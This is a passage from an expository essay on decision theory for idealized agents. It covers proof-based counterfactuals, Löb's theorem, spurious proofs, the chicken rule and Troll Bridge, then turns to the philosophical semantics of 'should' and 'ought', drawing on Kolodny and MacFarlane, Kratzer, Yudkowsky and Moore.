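The same commenter noticed a limit to Slepnev's result. When the agent acts on "if agent() = 1, then world() = 1,000,000", it makes the "if" part true and gets the million. It doesn't take action 2, so no outcome confirms the statement about that action. Saying the agent "would" have got 1,000 means only that its search found that theorem.

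One can still ask whether provable implications behave as a "would" ought to. In 1998 David Galles and Judea Pearl stated three axioms for counterfactuals in causal models, which we can put roughly like this:

- **Effectiveness.** If *x* were true, *x* would be true.
- **Composition.** If *w* would be true given *x*, then supposing *x* and *w* together has the same consequences as supposing *x* alone.
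- **Reversibility.** If *x* and *w* would lead to *y*, and *x* and *y* would lead to *w*, then *x* alone would lead to *y*.

If "*x* would lead to *y*" means that "if *x*, then *y*" is provable, the first two axioms always hold, but the third can fail. Suppose a host invites Ann and Bob, and each will come if and only if the other does. If the host invites them and Bob comes, then Ann comes, and likewise with Ann and Bob swapped. It doesn't follow that Ann comes if the host invites them, because both might stay at home. This failure seems harmless, since nothing in the example determines whether they come.

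Veltman, in *Counterfactuals, the standard theory*, gives a more general reason for doubt. He argues that a counterfactual can't mean that an implication is necessary, because necessary implications obey principles that counterfactuals don't. The usual example is that adding a condition can make a true counterfactual false. A dry match would light if struck, but not if it were struck and wet. A proof, however, remains valid whatever premises we add. If the code of world() makes the match dry, then "struck and wet" contradicts the code, and from that contradiction we can prove both that the match lights and that it doesn't. So the method gives no useful answer about wet matches unless the agent's own output could wet them. Slepnev acknowledged a restriction of this kind, claiming to have explained only an agent's counterfactuals about itself.

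### Löb's theorem

The method can fail even for the agent's own actions, and explaining how requires a theorem that the logician Martin Löb proved in 1955. *AI cooperation in practice* introduces the theorem with a puzzle. A program has access to its own code and searches for a proof, up to some enormous length, that it returns 1. It returns 1 if it finds such a proof and 0 otherwise. Which does it return?

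Either answer looks possible at first. Perhaps there is a proof and the program finds it, or perhaps there is no proof and the program returns 0. Löb's theorem settles the matter:

If "if X is provable, then X is true" is itself provable, then X is provable.

Let X be "the program returns 1". If X is provable, the program will find the proof and return 1, which makes X true. We can prove this just by reading the code. By Löb's theorem, X is therefore provable, and the program returns 1. (Strictly, this needs a version of the theorem for proofs of limited length, which holds when the limit is high enough.)

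Löb's theorem is strange because we would expect to be able to prove "if X is provable, then X is true" for every X. When X is "0 = 1", that sentence means that "0 = 1" has no proof, which is to say that the system is consistent. By Löb's theorem, the sentence is provable only if "0 = 1" is provable too, so we again get Gödel's result that a consistent system cannot prove its own consistency.

A second version of the puzzle has two programs whose code may be quite different. Each searches for a proof that both will return the same value, returns 1 if it finds one, and otherwise returns 0. By a similar argument, both return 1. If 1 means cooperating in a prisoner's dilemma, they cooperate without being copies of each other. Such a program defects against an opponent that always defects, because if it proved that both return the same value, it would return 1 while the opponent returned 0, and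 it would have proved something false.

### A valid argument for taking $5

A spurious proof is a valid proof that an action leads to a bad outcome, which holds only because the agent, having found it, doesn't take the action. Benja Fallenstein was the first to point out that such proofs threaten agents like Slepnev's. Slepnev constructed an example in *An example of self-fulfilling spurious proofs in UDT* (2012), which he published under the name cousin_it. (UDT stands for updateless decision theory, in which an agent chooses a policy without first updating on what it has observed.)

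An agent can take either $5 or $10. A separate program, the searcher, looks for proofs and passes one to the agent. The agent checks it, and if it is a valid proof that some action is best, the agent takes that action. Let X be the following statement:

"If the agent takes the $5, it gets $5, and if it doesn't take the $5, it gets at most $5."

The second half looks plainly wrong, since the alternative is $10. But suppose the searcher looks only for proofs of X.

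1. Suppose X is provable.
2. The searcher will eventually find a proof of X and pass it to the agent.
3. The agent will check the proof, see that it is valid and take the $5.
4. The first half of X is then true, because the agent takes the $5 and gets $5.
5. The second half is also true, because its "if" part is false.
6. So if X is provable, X is true.
7. Steps 1 to 6 rely only on the code of the programs, so we can turn them into a proof in Peano arithmetic. By Löb's theorem, X is provable.
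8. The searcher finds the proof, and the agent takes the $5.

Every step is valid, and Peano arithmetic is still consistent. Nesov remarked that the searcher differs from an ordinary one only in ignoring the natural proofs, and that this alone makes the conclusion of its preferred proof true. An agent that accepts any valid argument can be led to any action.

Even a searcher that isn't malicious can find the spurious proof first. Suppose world() performs a long calculation before it pays out the $10. The natural proof that $10 is better has to include that calculation, but the spurious proof for the $5 can skip it. A programmer who sensibly decided to try short proofs first might therefore get the spurious one. If the long calculation ended in a payment of $0 instead, the same spurious proof would lead the agent to the right choice by accident.

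Slepnev's first agent has some protection against spurious proofs, because it doesn't stop at the first proof it finds. If it found both a spurious proof that an action yields $0 and the natural proof that the same action yields $10, it could derive any utility for that action and would take it. It loses this protection when the natural proof is longer than the limit.

### Playing chicken with the universe

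The repair is a rule that became known as the chicken rule: if the agent finds a proof that it won't take an action, it takes that action immediately. It is the trick of the box that flashes the opposite color, now built into the agent. Nesov formulated the rule, and *A model of UDT with a halting oracle*, which Slepnev posted in 2011, combines it with an imaginary device that can say of any program whether it will ever stop. With this halting oracle, the agent can find out whether a statement has a proof of any length. It then does the following:

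1. If there is a proof that it won't take some action, it takes that action.
2. Otherwise, for each action, it finds a utility that provably follows. If some action has none, it gives up.
3. It takes the action with the highest utility.

In the choice between $5 and $10, the natural proofs follow from the code. Suppose there were also a proof that taking the $10 yields $0. Together with the natural proof, it would show that the agent doesn't take the $10. By the first rule, the agent would then take an action it had proved it wouldn't take, so the formal system would contain a proof of something false. If the system is sound, meaning that everything provable in it is true, there is no such proof, and the agent takes the $10.

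The rule also blocks the argument from Löb's theorem. In the earlier example, a proof of the bad statement made the statement true. With the rule, a proof that the $10 is worthless would make the agent take it and get $10, so the statement would be false.

This result depends on several assumptions. The system has to be sound, which is a stronger requirement than consistency. If it contained a proof that the agent won't take the $10, and the agent took it, the system would be unsound. But it might still be consistent, because the agent consulted an oracle and the system might not contain a proof that the agent does take the $10. The agent also needs a provable utility for every action, which it often won't have when chance or other players are involved. Finally, it needs a halting oracle, which nobody can build.

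The oracle removed the limit on proof length. Slepnev called this limit a "magic constant" because nothing in the world's code determines it. Without a limit, an agent with no chicken rule might stop at a spurious proof before reaching the natural one. With the oracle and the rule, the best action is the one that is provably best in the agent's formal system, if there is one. This definition is exact, but a machine could only approximate it.

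Soares and Fallenstein present a version without an explicit chicken rule. The agent checks outcomes in order from best to worst, and takes the first action that provably leads to the outcome it is checking. If there were a proof that it won't take the $5, there would also be a proof that taking the $5 leads to the $10 outcome, since anything follows from a false premise. The agent would then take the $5, so a sound system contains no proof that it won't.

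Some people find the chicken rule unsatisfying because the agent seems to deliberately keep itself from knowing what it will do. If its logic is sound, the rule never applies, so the agent never has to take an action it has proved it won't take. But it isn't clear that an agent able to rewrite its own code would keep the rule.

Occasional random actions look like a simpler way to keep the agent uncertain about its choice. The difficulty is that world() may contain several copies of the agent. Take Slepnev's program for Newcomb's problem, and suppose that an agent otherwise inclined to take both boxes acts at random 2% of the time, choosing each option equally often. Its average results are as follows:

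| | When it takes only the closed box | When it takes both boxes |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction and choice share one random draw | $1,000,000 | $1,000 |
| Prediction and choice have separate draws | $10,000 | $11,000 |

With separate draws, the agent learns to take both boxes, as Bob might have done with his quantum dice. A shared draw gives the answer Slepnev wanted. But he pointed out that whoever makes every copy share a draw must already know where the copies are, which the agent was supposed to work out for itself.

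### Judging someone else's choice

The chicken rule helps only an agent that is evaluating its own options. Soares and Fallenstein give the example of a program that always returns Low. Its possible choices, High, Med and Low, have utilities of 3, 2 and 1. An observer asks which choice would have been best. The observer can easily prove that the program never returns Med, and therefore that if it returns Med, it gets 3. The observer may then conclude that Med was the best choice. The program can't refute this by returning Med, because it doesn't consult proofs.

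*Third-person counterfactuals* distinguishes two kinds of counterfactual. An agent needs a first-person counterfactual to decide whether to do X, and someone judging whether another agent should have done X needs a third-person one. Agents of Slepnev's type use the first kind, but proving that such an agent is optimal requires the second. The proof discussed in the paper compares the agent with a different agent in its place, not with the same agent acting differently.

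Soares and Fallenstein describe a game of Slepnev's in which a person and a proof-searching agent each write down a number from 0 to 10. If the numbers add up to 10 or less, each player gets the number of dollars they wrote. Otherwise both get nothing. The person doesn't know how the agent works but has heard that it is an excellent predictor, so she writes 9. The agent simulates her, proves that 1 is the best reply, and writes 1. It gets $1 and she gets $9. All of its proofs are correct, but it would have done better if she had thought it less capable.

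### The troll under the bridge

In *Troll Bridge*, Abram Demski, who researches theories of rational agents, describes a problem for the chicken rule and credits the results to Sam Eisenstat. An agent wants to cross a bridge, but it can wade through the stream instead. A troll will blow up the bridge if the agent crosses for a dumb reason, which in the first version means that the agent's logic, Peano arithmetic, is inconsistent.

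| | Peano arithmetic is consistent | Peano arithmetic is inconsistent |
|---|---|---|
| Cross the bridge | 10 | −10 |
| Wade through the stream | 0 | 0 |

Nearly all mathematicians believe that Peano arithmetic is consistent, so the bridge is safe. Suppose the agent crosses only if it proves that crossing yields 10. It can reason as follows:

1. Suppose it is provable that crossing yields −10, and suppose that I cross.
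2. By my code, I cross only if it is also provable that crossing yields 10.
3. If both are provable, it is provable that I don't cross. But I do cross, and anyone can prove that by checking my code and the proof I acted on. So Peano arithmetic is inconsistent.
4. The troll therefore blows up the bridge, and I get −10.
5. So if it is provable that crossing yields −10, then crossing does yield −10.
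6. By Löb's theorem, it is provable that crossing yields −10.

Wading provably yields 0, so the agent wades. Demski objects to the reasoning behind this choice, because the agent should be unsure whether the bridge would explode, but it is certain that it would. The agent also reasons as if crossing could make arithmetic inconsistent. Demski doesn't object to the choice itself, since the bridge is safe only if the agent's logic is consistent, and the agent can't prove that it is.

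A commenter thought the reasoning was sane, because an agent that crosses must have proved that crossing is a good idea, and so must have proved its own consistency, which only an inconsistent system can do. Demski replied that a chess player considering a move should work out what follows on the board, without assuming that she must have gone mad to make it. Otherwise she may avoid a good move only because it looks mad, when it looks mad only because she avoids it. The commenter answered that if someone would jump off a roof only after a false proof that jumping was wise, they don't choose to be insane by jumping.

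The commenter's defense seems adequate for an agent that can act only on proofs. It is less convincing in Demski's second version, where the agent weighs probabilities. This agent assigns probability zero to anything it can refute. If its probability of crossing is zero, it crosses, which is a form of the chicken rule. Otherwise it takes the option with the higher expected utility, and wades if the expected utilities are equal. The troll blows up the bridge if the agent crosses because of the chicken rule.

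Suppose again that the agent can prove that crossing yields −10. It would then expect −10 from the bridge and 0 from the stream, so it could cross only because of the chicken rule, in which case the troll would blow up the bridge. By Löb's theorem, the agent can therefore prove that crossing yields −10, so it wades through the stream.

The size of the loss makes no difference. If the loss from the explosion were only 0.000001, an agent that gave the bridge even a one-in-a-million chance of holding should cross for the 10, but this agent is certain that the bridge won't hold. Yet if it ignored the proof and crossed because it expected a gain, it would get 10.

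Demski compares the mistake to one that critics attribute to evidential decision theory. In a standard example, a brain lesion causes both cancer and a desire to smoke, while smoking itself is harmless. Someone who gives up smoking because it would be a sign of the lesion gains nothing. In his view, proof-based agents also treat an action as an observation and infer what else must be true if it happens. The walker who thought that leaving her umbrella would be a sign of a house fire reasoned the same way.

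Experience doesn't necessarily solve the problem. Demski considers an agent that faces the bridge repeatedly and sometimes acts at random, with a troll that also punishes random crossings. Such an agent may cross safely for a long time, collecting 10 on each deliberate crossing, until it finds the proof and stops. An agent that learns by trial and error and does no logical reasoning can keep crossing if its initial estimate of the value of crossing is high enough.

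One commenter objected that the argument depends on what the agent does when it finds no useful proof. Demski answered that the troll can be adapted to each version of the agent. The chicken rule protects agents from spurious proofs, which are much more common than trolls, but agents that use it refuse to cross the bridge. Demski draws no firm conclusion, but suggests that Troll Bridge may be too hard, or that agents may need a different account of what would happen if they acted otherwise.

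### Supposing the impossible

Such an account would have to cover counterpossibles. Soares and Fallenstein ask which laws of logic would fail if a deterministic algorithm returned something other than what it actually returns, and how the failure would affect other algorithms. They aren't sure the question is meaningful. They think progress might come from a theory of logical uncertainty, which would specify how confident to be in a mathematical statement that nobody has yet proved or refuted.

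Kocurek is more hopeful, even about artificial agents that are certain of their own code and so may be unable to avoid counterpossibles. Philosophers have proposed several ways to make sense of counterpossibles. Some add impossible worlds to the possible ones and look for the nearest. Others extend causal models to include mathematical facts, as functional decision theory does.

Schwarz had worried that impossible suppositions would break the rules of probability. If we suppose that A is both true and false, then A and "not A" each get a probability of 1, although their probabilities should add up to 1. Kocurek replies that "not" has two meanings here. The theorist describing the agent uses the ordinary meaning, and with that meaning the probabilities still add up to 1. Under the impossible supposition, the agent's "not" no longer means quite the same thing.

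He suggests treating counterpossibles in general as changes of interpretation. To suppose that 6,288 + 1,048 is 7,335, we can read "+" as an operation that gives 7,335 for these two numbers, then look at what else would be true on that reading. This requires no impossible world, and people already know how to reason with words in unusual senses.

But we still have to decide what the new operation gives for 6,289 + 1,048. Kocurek accepts that only some reinterpretations are reasonable and that context determines which. In Troll Bridge, if the agent reinterprets only the symbol for its own output, arithmetic remains consistent and the bridge holds, but if it also lets the meaning of "provable" change to fit, the bridge may explode. Kocurek's method explains what each supposition means, but it doesn't determine which one a programmer should build in.

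### Learning what would happen

Kocurek also suggests that artificial agents could learn which ways of evaluating counterpossibles give them the most utility. Benson-Tilsen, in *Training Garrabrant inductors to predict counterfactuals*, sketches a scheme for learning counterfactual predictions with a logical inductor, an algorithm that assigns probabilities to mathematical statements before anyone has proved or disproved them. The algorithm works like a betting market in which small programs, called traders, gain influence by predicting well. In this scheme, each trader receives a possible action and bets on what would follow from it. The agent uses the resulting probabilities to compare its options.

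The market can only settle bets about actions that earlier agents took. A trader that is accurate about those and predicts disaster for every other action never loses money on its false warnings. If the agent believes the warnings, it will never take the actions that would show they are false. Benson-Tilsen thinks the scheme probably suffers from spurious counterfactuals and offers it only as a starting point.

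Random actions would test the warnings, and this can work well in a design that uses reflective oracles. A reflective oracle is an imaginary device that answers questions about programs, including programs that consult the oracle. The agent explores by taking a random action with a small probability ε, and otherwise takes the action it expects to be best. It doesn't know in advance how to compute its counterfactuals, so it chooses the method with the highest expected utility. In the problems the design covers, the agent provably gets as much utility as any agent that explores at the same rate can get. It also usually estimates the utility of its chosen action accurately. When it isn't exploring, the error is less than 4√ε times the largest possible utility, with a probability of at least 1 − √ε. If ε is 0.01%, the error is below 4% of the largest possible utility at least 99% of the time.

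That family leaves out Troll Bridge, because results in the family can't depend on whether an action was random. If we modified the design to include the troll, the agent would not cross.

Löb's theorem also makes it hard for an agent to trust its future self. If the agent may act only on proofs, it has to prove that its successor's proofs are reliable, which is close to proving its own consistency. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) sketches conditions under which agents that maximize expected utility keep their properties over time, for several versions of updateless decision theory. It builds on Stuart Armstrong's observation that the obstacle doesn't apply to agents that reason with probabilities. These results bear on whether an agent would preserve its way of making decisions, but they don't by themselves determine what it should expect from an action it won't take.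 An agent could therefore preserve a method that stops it from crossing a safe bridge.

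## "Should" as the best of the options by a given standard

Whichever account of "would" an agent uses, it ends up with a number for each option, which is that option's expected utility. In the simplest reduction of "should", saying that the agent should take an option means that the option has the highest expected utility. Calculating expected utility requires a list of options, which comes from an account of "could", and the outcome of each option in each state, which comes from an account of "would". It also requires a probability for each state and a utility function. This definition doesn't contain "should" or a synonym, and a program can compute it. In *Possibility and Could-ness*, Yudkowsky similarly describes an algorithm that works out which state each output would lead to, then returns the output whose state ranks highest in its preference ordering. A commenter on Salamon's essay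 remarked that "should" seems to be nothing more than picking the largest number from a finished list, which isn't complicated.

If that is right, people who disagree about what someone should do must either disagree about one of the inputs or mean different things by "should".

### Two-boxers who expect to be poorer

In Newcomb's problem, everyone agrees that the agent has two options and wants money. Salamon therefore argued that people who disagree about what the agent should do disagree about which kind of counterfactual "should" refers to.

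Causal decision theorists provide a test of this claim, because many of them admit that agents who take one box end up richer. *On Functional Decision Theory*, a critique of Yudkowsky and Soares, grants that almost everyone who takes one box gets a million dollars, while most people who take both leave with $1,000. It still calls taking both rational, because doing so guarantees $1,000 more than taking one. Defenders of this view often add that irrational people are still irrational when a predictor rewards them.

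Suppose an agent took both boxes and found the closed one empty. The two sides can agree on both of the following statements:

- If she had left the $1,000 behind on this occasion, she would have gone home with nothing.
- If she were the sort of agent who takes only the closed box, she would probably have gone home with $1,000,000.

Yudkowsky and Soares disagree with their critic about which statement is relevant to what the agent should do. They judge a pattern of behavior by how good it is for her, while the critic judges the single act. This disagreement supports Salamon's diagnosis.

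Others in the debate fit it less well. An evidential decision theorist can accept that the agent would get $1,000 more by taking both boxes but deny that "should" depends on any counterfactual. *Why would you do that?*, by a causal decision theorist, expresses more confidence that taking both is right than about how to spell out "would". This suggests that people sometimes pick a counterfactual to fit a verdict they have already reached.

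Giving each side its own word for "should" wouldn't help the agent decide what to do. Everyone might then agree that she should₁ take both boxes, because that act has the better consequences, and that she should₂ take one, because the policy of taking one has the better consequences. But she can't do both, so she would still have to decide which "should" to act on.

### Ten miners in two shafts

The probabilities matter as much as the counterfactuals. Kolodny and MacFarlane (2010), in *Ifs and Oughts*, discuss ten miners who are trapped together in one of two shafts while flood water rises. The rescuers don't know which shaft the miners are in and have enough sandbags to block only one. Blocking the right shaft saves everyone, and blocking the wrong one drowns everyone. If the rescuers block neither, the water will half fill both shafts and drown only the lowest miner. *A Partition-Based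 Semantics for Deontic Modals* (2026) makes the two shafts equally likely, which gives these numbers of survivors:

| | Miners in shaft A | Miners in shaft B | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Block shaft A | 10 | 0 | 5 |
| Block shaft B | 0 | 10 | 5 |
| Block neither | 9 | 9 | 9 |

The rescuers should block neither shaft, although they know that this is not their best option given where the miners really are. Blocking shaft A is better only if the probability that the miners are there is above 90%.

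An adviser who knows that the miners are in shaft A then tells the rescuers, "No, you ought to block shaft A." Kolodny and MacFarlane think he is disagreeing with the rescuers, and that the disagreement is hard to explain. If "ought" refers to what is best given the rescuers' information, the adviser is wrong, because that information favors blocking neither shaft. If it refers to what is best given all the facts, the rescuers were already wrong before he spoke, and people who lack some of the facts can hardly use the word to make decisions. Many philosophers therefore distinguish a subjective "ought" from an objective one. But then the adviser and the rescuers are talking about different things, and he has no reason to say "No".

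Two senses may not be enough, either. Kolodny and MacFarlane describe another adviser, who doesn't know where the miners are but understands how the water will flow. If the rescuers leave both shafts open, a wall will collapse and send all the water into B. If they block A, the sandbags will eventually give way and each shaft will half fill.

| | Miners in shaft A | Miners in shaft B | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
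| Block shaft A | 9 | 9 | 9 |
| Block shaft B | 0 | 10 | 5 |
| Block neither | 10 | 0 | 5 |

This adviser says the rescuers ought to block shaft A. That isn't the best choice given all the facts, since another option would save all ten, or given what the rescuers knew. A third sense of "ought" would cover this case, but other advisers would require more senses.

A program needs only one formula for all these cases if its programmer specifies whose information goes into it. But the formula doesn't explain why the adviser says "No". Kolodny and MacFarlane propose that the truth of an "ought" statement depends on the information of whoever is assessing it, so the adviser, judging by what he knows, can correctly call the rescuers' statement false. Alternatively, he and the rescuers may be giving different answers to the same practical question of what to do with the sandbags.

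### "If" and "ought"

The miners also seem to produce a contradiction. Most people who hear the story accept all of these statements:

1. We ought to block neither shaft.
2. If the miners are in A, we ought to block A.
3. If they are in B, we ought to block B.
4. The miners are in shaft A or shaft B.

By ordinary logic, the last three imply that we ought to block A or we ought to block B, which conflicts with the first. A shorter argument starts from the claim that we ought to block neither shaft, so it isn't true that we ought to block A. But if the miners are in A, we ought to block A, so they aren't in A. The same reasoning shows that they aren't in B. As Kolodny and MacFarlane point out, we can't find out where the miners are by thinking about what we ought to do.

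They conclude that modus ponens, the rule that lets us infer Q from P and "if P, then Q", is not valid in general for the ordinary English "if". On their account, we evaluate "if the miners are in A, we ought to block A" by adding "the miners are in A" to our information. With that information, blocking A saves ten, blocking B saves none and blocking neither saves nine. But the miners may be in A without our knowing it, and then the original averages of 5, 5 and 9 still apply.

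The rule remains safe if we already know P, or if Q doesn't depend on anyone's information. From "if the miners are in A, they have a jackhammer" and the fact that they are in A, we can conclude that they have one. The problem affects "must" as well as "ought". Suppose that either the butler or the nephew committed a murder. If the butler did it, it must have happened in the morning, and if the nephew did it, it must have happened in the evening. It doesn't follow that it must have happened in the morning or that it must have happened in the evening, because we may have no idea which.

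*A Partition-Based Semantics for Deontic Modals* also rejects the rule. In *Modus Ponens and the Logic of Dominance Reasoning*, Charlow reports a fairly broad consensus that one can avoid Kolodny and MacFarlane's conclusion with the right notion of logical consequence. But he offers a new counterexample to modus ponens, and jokes that if the rule is valid, you should take up smoking.

One bad argument of this kind is that you should smoke whether or not you are going to get cancer. If you are, you may as well enjoy yourself, and if you aren't, smoking will do you no harm. The argument is bad because smoking affects whether you get cancer.

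The best-known argument for taking both boxes in Newcomb's problem is that the agent should take both if the closed box is full and should take both if it is empty, so she should take both. A causal decision theorist thinks this argument is sound because the agent's choice has no effect on what is in the closed box. An evidential decision theorist can accept both "if" statements and reject the conclusion. The logic of "should" therefore doesn't settle whether she should take both boxes without a decision about "would".

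### The best of the possible worlds

Linguists have an influential account of "ought" that doesn't mention expected utility. Angelika Kratzer developed it over several decades and presents a revised version in *The Notional Category of Modality* (2012). According to von Fintel's *The best we can (expect to) get?* (2012), "it ought to be that *p*" is true when *p* holds in all the best of the relevant possible worlds. The context determines which worlds are relevant, usually by holding certain circumstances fixed, and supplies the standard for ranking them, so the same word can be used for laws, morals and chess.

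Because the account ranks whole worlds rather than options, it can conflict with the expected-utility formula. The best world for the walker is the one where she leaves her umbrella at home and it doesn't rain. If we rank worlds by their utilities, she ought to leave the umbrella even when the chance of rain is 99%. Similarly, in the best worlds the rescuers block the right shaft and save everyone, so it seems they ought to block a shaft.

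Von Fintel replies that the ranking can depend on what the rescuers know. A world where they save ten miners by a reckless guess may rank below a world where they safely save nine. The best worlds are then those where they block neither shaft, which is the right result. He and Kratzer both think decision theory may justify a ranking like this without being part of what "ought" means.

But with this ranking, "if the miners are in shaft A, we ought to block shaft A" is false, because the rescuers would still be guessing. Von Fintel suggests that people who accept the sentence either have an objective "ought" in mind or take it as short for "if we *learn* that the miners are in shaft A". He supports this with a case in which observers evaluate a rescue team they can't communicate with. When one observer says, "If the miners are in shaft A, the rescuers ought to block it," the sentence sounds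 false to von Fintel, because the rescuers don't know where the miners are.

Carr gives a good counterexample to the "if we learn" reading in *Deontic Modals Without Decision Theory*. Someone wants her scarf, which is in the closet, but she doesn't want to find out what her partner bought for her birthday. The present is in the closet only if it is clothing, which is unlikely. So she should look in the closet, although if her partner bought her clothing, she shouldn't. But if she already *knows* her partner bought her clothing, there is no surprise left to spoil and she may as well get the scarf, so "if" can't mean "if she learns" here.

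Carr also criticizes a repair by Fabrizio Cariani, Stefan Kaufmann and Magdalena Kaufmann, which ranks options by what each one guarantees. This works for the miners, since only blocking neither shaft guarantees any survivors. But suppose either envelope A or envelope B contains $10, envelope C contains $9, and you are 97% confident that the $10 is in A. A is worth $9.70 on average, but the repaired account still ranks C highest because A and B guarantee nothing.

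Carr concludes that the meaning of "should" must leave room for different decision rules, with context determining which applies. You should take A if you want the highest average, or C if you care only about the worst case. A defender of expected utility can often reproduce the cautious choice by changing the utilities. If you need $9 for the bus home, $9 may have a utility of 9.9 for you and $10 a utility of only 10, so C has an expected utility of 9.9 and A has 9.7. Still, a speaker who says you should play it safe isn't misusing the word. The simplest reduction therefore covers only one common use of "should", where the rule is to maximize expected utility.

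### Professor Procrastinate

What someone should do can also change when the probabilities and the standard stay the same. Frank Jackson and Robert Pargetter made this point in 1986 with the case of Professor Procrastinate, whom an editor has invited to review a book. He is the best person for the job and has the time. The best thing he could do is accept and write the review. But if he accepted, he would keep putting it off and never write it, which would be worse than declining.

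Let accepting and writing be worth 10, declining 5, and accepting without writing 0.

| Options on the list | Values | What he should do |
|---|---|---|
| Accept; decline | 0; 5 | decline |
| Accept and write; accept and don't write; decline | 10; 0; 5 | accept and write |

Actualists think he should decline, because accepting would in fact lead to the worst result. An editor who knew he was lazy would be foolish to urge him to accept. Possibilists think he should accept, because accepting is part of the best thing he can do. Nothing prevents him from writing, and it seems wrong for his laziness to release him from an obligation.

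On Kratzer's account, if he ought to accept and write, he ought to accept, because he accepts in every world where he does both. An actualist who says that he ought to accept and write but ought not to accept has to reject this inference. Von Fintel observes that the two halves of the actualist's claim sound contradictory when someone says them together, and he thinks each sounds true only because the context changes in between. We assume that he won't write when we say that he ought not to accept, but we treat his writing as possible when we say that he ought to accept and write. Von Fintel also cites an older example from Hans Kamp. A man below the window of a burning house ought to tell the frightened girl inside to jump and then catch her, but if he isn't going to catch her, he certainly ought not to tell her to jump.

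The same inference has an odd consequence, which the philosopher Alf Ross noticed in 1941. If you ought to mail a letter, you ought to mail it or burn it. Von Fintel accepts this as true but misleading, since saying it would suggest that you may do either. The suggestion usually disappears in negative sentences. For example, "You don't have to wear a tie or a scarf" means neither is required.

*Monotonicity and Inadvisable Oughts* (2020) uses the miners case to defend actualism. If the miners are in shaft A, then given all the facts you should block shaft A. But whether you should block *a* shaft depends on which one you would block. If you would block B, everyone would drown, so it is not true that you should block a shaft.

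What an agent should decide depends partly on what it can settle now. Accepting today doesn't settle whether the professor will write the review next month, so he should treat that as something to predict. Even Levi, who denied that agents have probabilities for their present options, allowed them for future choices. If the professor thinks he has a probability *q* of writing, accepting is worth 10*q*, and he should accept only if *q* is above 50%. Hedden's view that options are decisions an agent can make now leads to the same advice. The possibilist is still right that if the professor accepts, he should write the review when the book arrives. The professor may also have a better option that neither list includes, such as accepting and giving a friend $500 to keep if the review is late.

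### The burglar's gloves

All of this takes the utility function as given. In the instrumental sense, an agent should do whatever best achieves what it wants. A burglar who wants to avoid leaving fingerprints should wear gloves. Someone who replies that he shouldn't burgle houses is using the moral "should", which doesn't seem to depend on what the burglar wants. The reply doesn't dispute that gloves would prevent fingerprints.

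Whether the walker should take her umbrella depends on the standard. By her full utilities, she should leave it at home when the chance of rain is 30%. If her only goal were to stay dry, she should take it, because that would raise her chance of staying dry from 70% to 100%. In *‘Ought’: Out of Order*, Finlay proposes that a normative "ought" is always relative to some end. He starts from sentences like "if you want to stay dry, you ought to take an umbrella", and argues that Kratzer's separate ranking of worlds is unnecessary. For Kolodny and MacFarlane, context determines the standard, which may be moral, legal or prudential. They note that people even talk about how an engine ought to work.

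Standards can also conflict. Von Fintel imagines having a tax return and a journal review both due by midnight, with time for only one. If we combine his obligations into one standard that doesn't rank either above the other, he ought to do one of the two, but neither one in particular. If we treat each obligation as a separate standard, he ought to do each, though he can't do both. The second description may be truer to how he feels, but an agent that has to act by midnight needs some way to choose.

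### Yudkowsky's fixed standard

Yudkowsky tried to reduce the moral "should" in *The Meaning of Right*, an essay from July 2008, published a few weeks after his account of "could". He noticed that "should" often spreads backward from results to the actions that lead to them, whereas the label "reachable" spreads forward from actions to their results. If a driver should be in Berkeley this evening, and the way there is through San Francisco, she should drive to San Francisco.

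The backward labels need a starting point, which in Yudkowsky's view is the many things people care about for their own sake, such as happiness, fairness and other people's lives, together with the ways people revise their views when they hear a good argument. "Should" refers to this standard, which is far too complicated for anyone to write down but is as definite as a question in arithmetic.

The standard also doesn't change when people's desires do. If a pill made everyone enjoy killing, they would want to kill, but they still shouldn't. If "should" meant "whatever I end up wanting", nobody could go wrong by acquiring terrible desires, just as a machine asked what it is about to display can't display a wrong answer.

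In another essay from that summer, Yudkowsky imagined creatures who care only about sorting pebbles into heaps with a prime number of pebbles, so that a heap of 13 is correct but a heap of 15 is not. On his account, the pebble sorters have no false beliefs about what people should do. They have a different standard, and translating their word for it as "should" would be a mistake. Nesov used "should" in this way when he said that a planet heading for Earth should turn aside, which was a claim about his own preferences, not the planet's.

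One difficulty is that people don't all care about the same things. If two people have different standards, "You should keep your promise" and "No, I shouldn't" might both be true, and they would be talking past each other like the adviser and the rescuers. Yudkowsky answered that human minds are built alike, so most moral disputes are about a standard that people share but haven't fully worked out. This is partly an empirical claim about what people would agree on after enough thought, and nobody has been able to test it.

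### Moore's open question

G. E. Moore gave the classic argument against any such reduction in *Principia Ethica* (1903). Suppose someone defines "good" as "pleasant". If the words meant the same thing, Moore argued, asking whether something pleasant is good would be as pointless as asking whether something good is good. But the first question is a sensible one. He thought the same argument worked against any definition of "good" in other terms. Similarly, it seems to make sense to ask of Yudkowsky's reduction, "This is what the standard people care about recommends, but should I do it?"

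The usual reply is that an open question can have a settled answer. Before the kinetic theory of gases, someone could have understood "hot" and "high mean kinetic energy" and still asked whether a gas with a high mean kinetic energy was hot, even though that energy determines the temperature of a dilute gas. The argument may therefore show only that a reduction is not obvious to everyone who knows the words. Yudkowsky's account also predicts that the question will stay open for any short definition. If the standard has hundreds of parts, a definition like "pleasant" will leave most of them out, and people will notice that something is missing.

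Terence Horgan and Mark Timmons objected in the 1990s that "should" does not behave like the names of physical things. Suppose people on a distant planet use "water" for a liquid with a different chemical composition. When they say that water isn't H₂O, they aren't disagreeing with us, because they are talking about something else. Now suppose they use "should" to guide their actions, as we do, but a different standard governs their use of it. When they say that people should sometimes do things we consider wrong, they do seem to be disagreeing with us. The pebble sorters raise the same problem for Yudkowsky's account. If they proposed to bury a city under a heap of 101 large pebbles, it would be strange to describe our quarrel with them as a difference in what we mean by "should".

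A defender can answer that this is a conflict over what to do, which people can have without disagreeing about any fact. Two people can both want the same chair, for example, while agreeing on all the facts. Philosophers called expressivists think much of moral language works this way. On their view, to say that someone should do something is partly to express a plan or an attitude, and no description of the facts could replace it.

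### Reasons and descriptions

Non-naturalists take Moore's side. They believe that there are facts about what people have reason to do, and that these differ in kind from the facts of physics and psychology. Derek Parfit imagined someone in a burning hotel who can survive only by jumping into a canal. The statement that jumping would best fulfill her desires describes her mind and the likely effects of jumping. Parfit argued that this is not the same as the fact that she has a reason to jump, even if it gives her that reason. By this argument, a reduction of "should" can be exact and computable and still leave out what matters, because no description of a standard implies that anyone has a reason to follow it.

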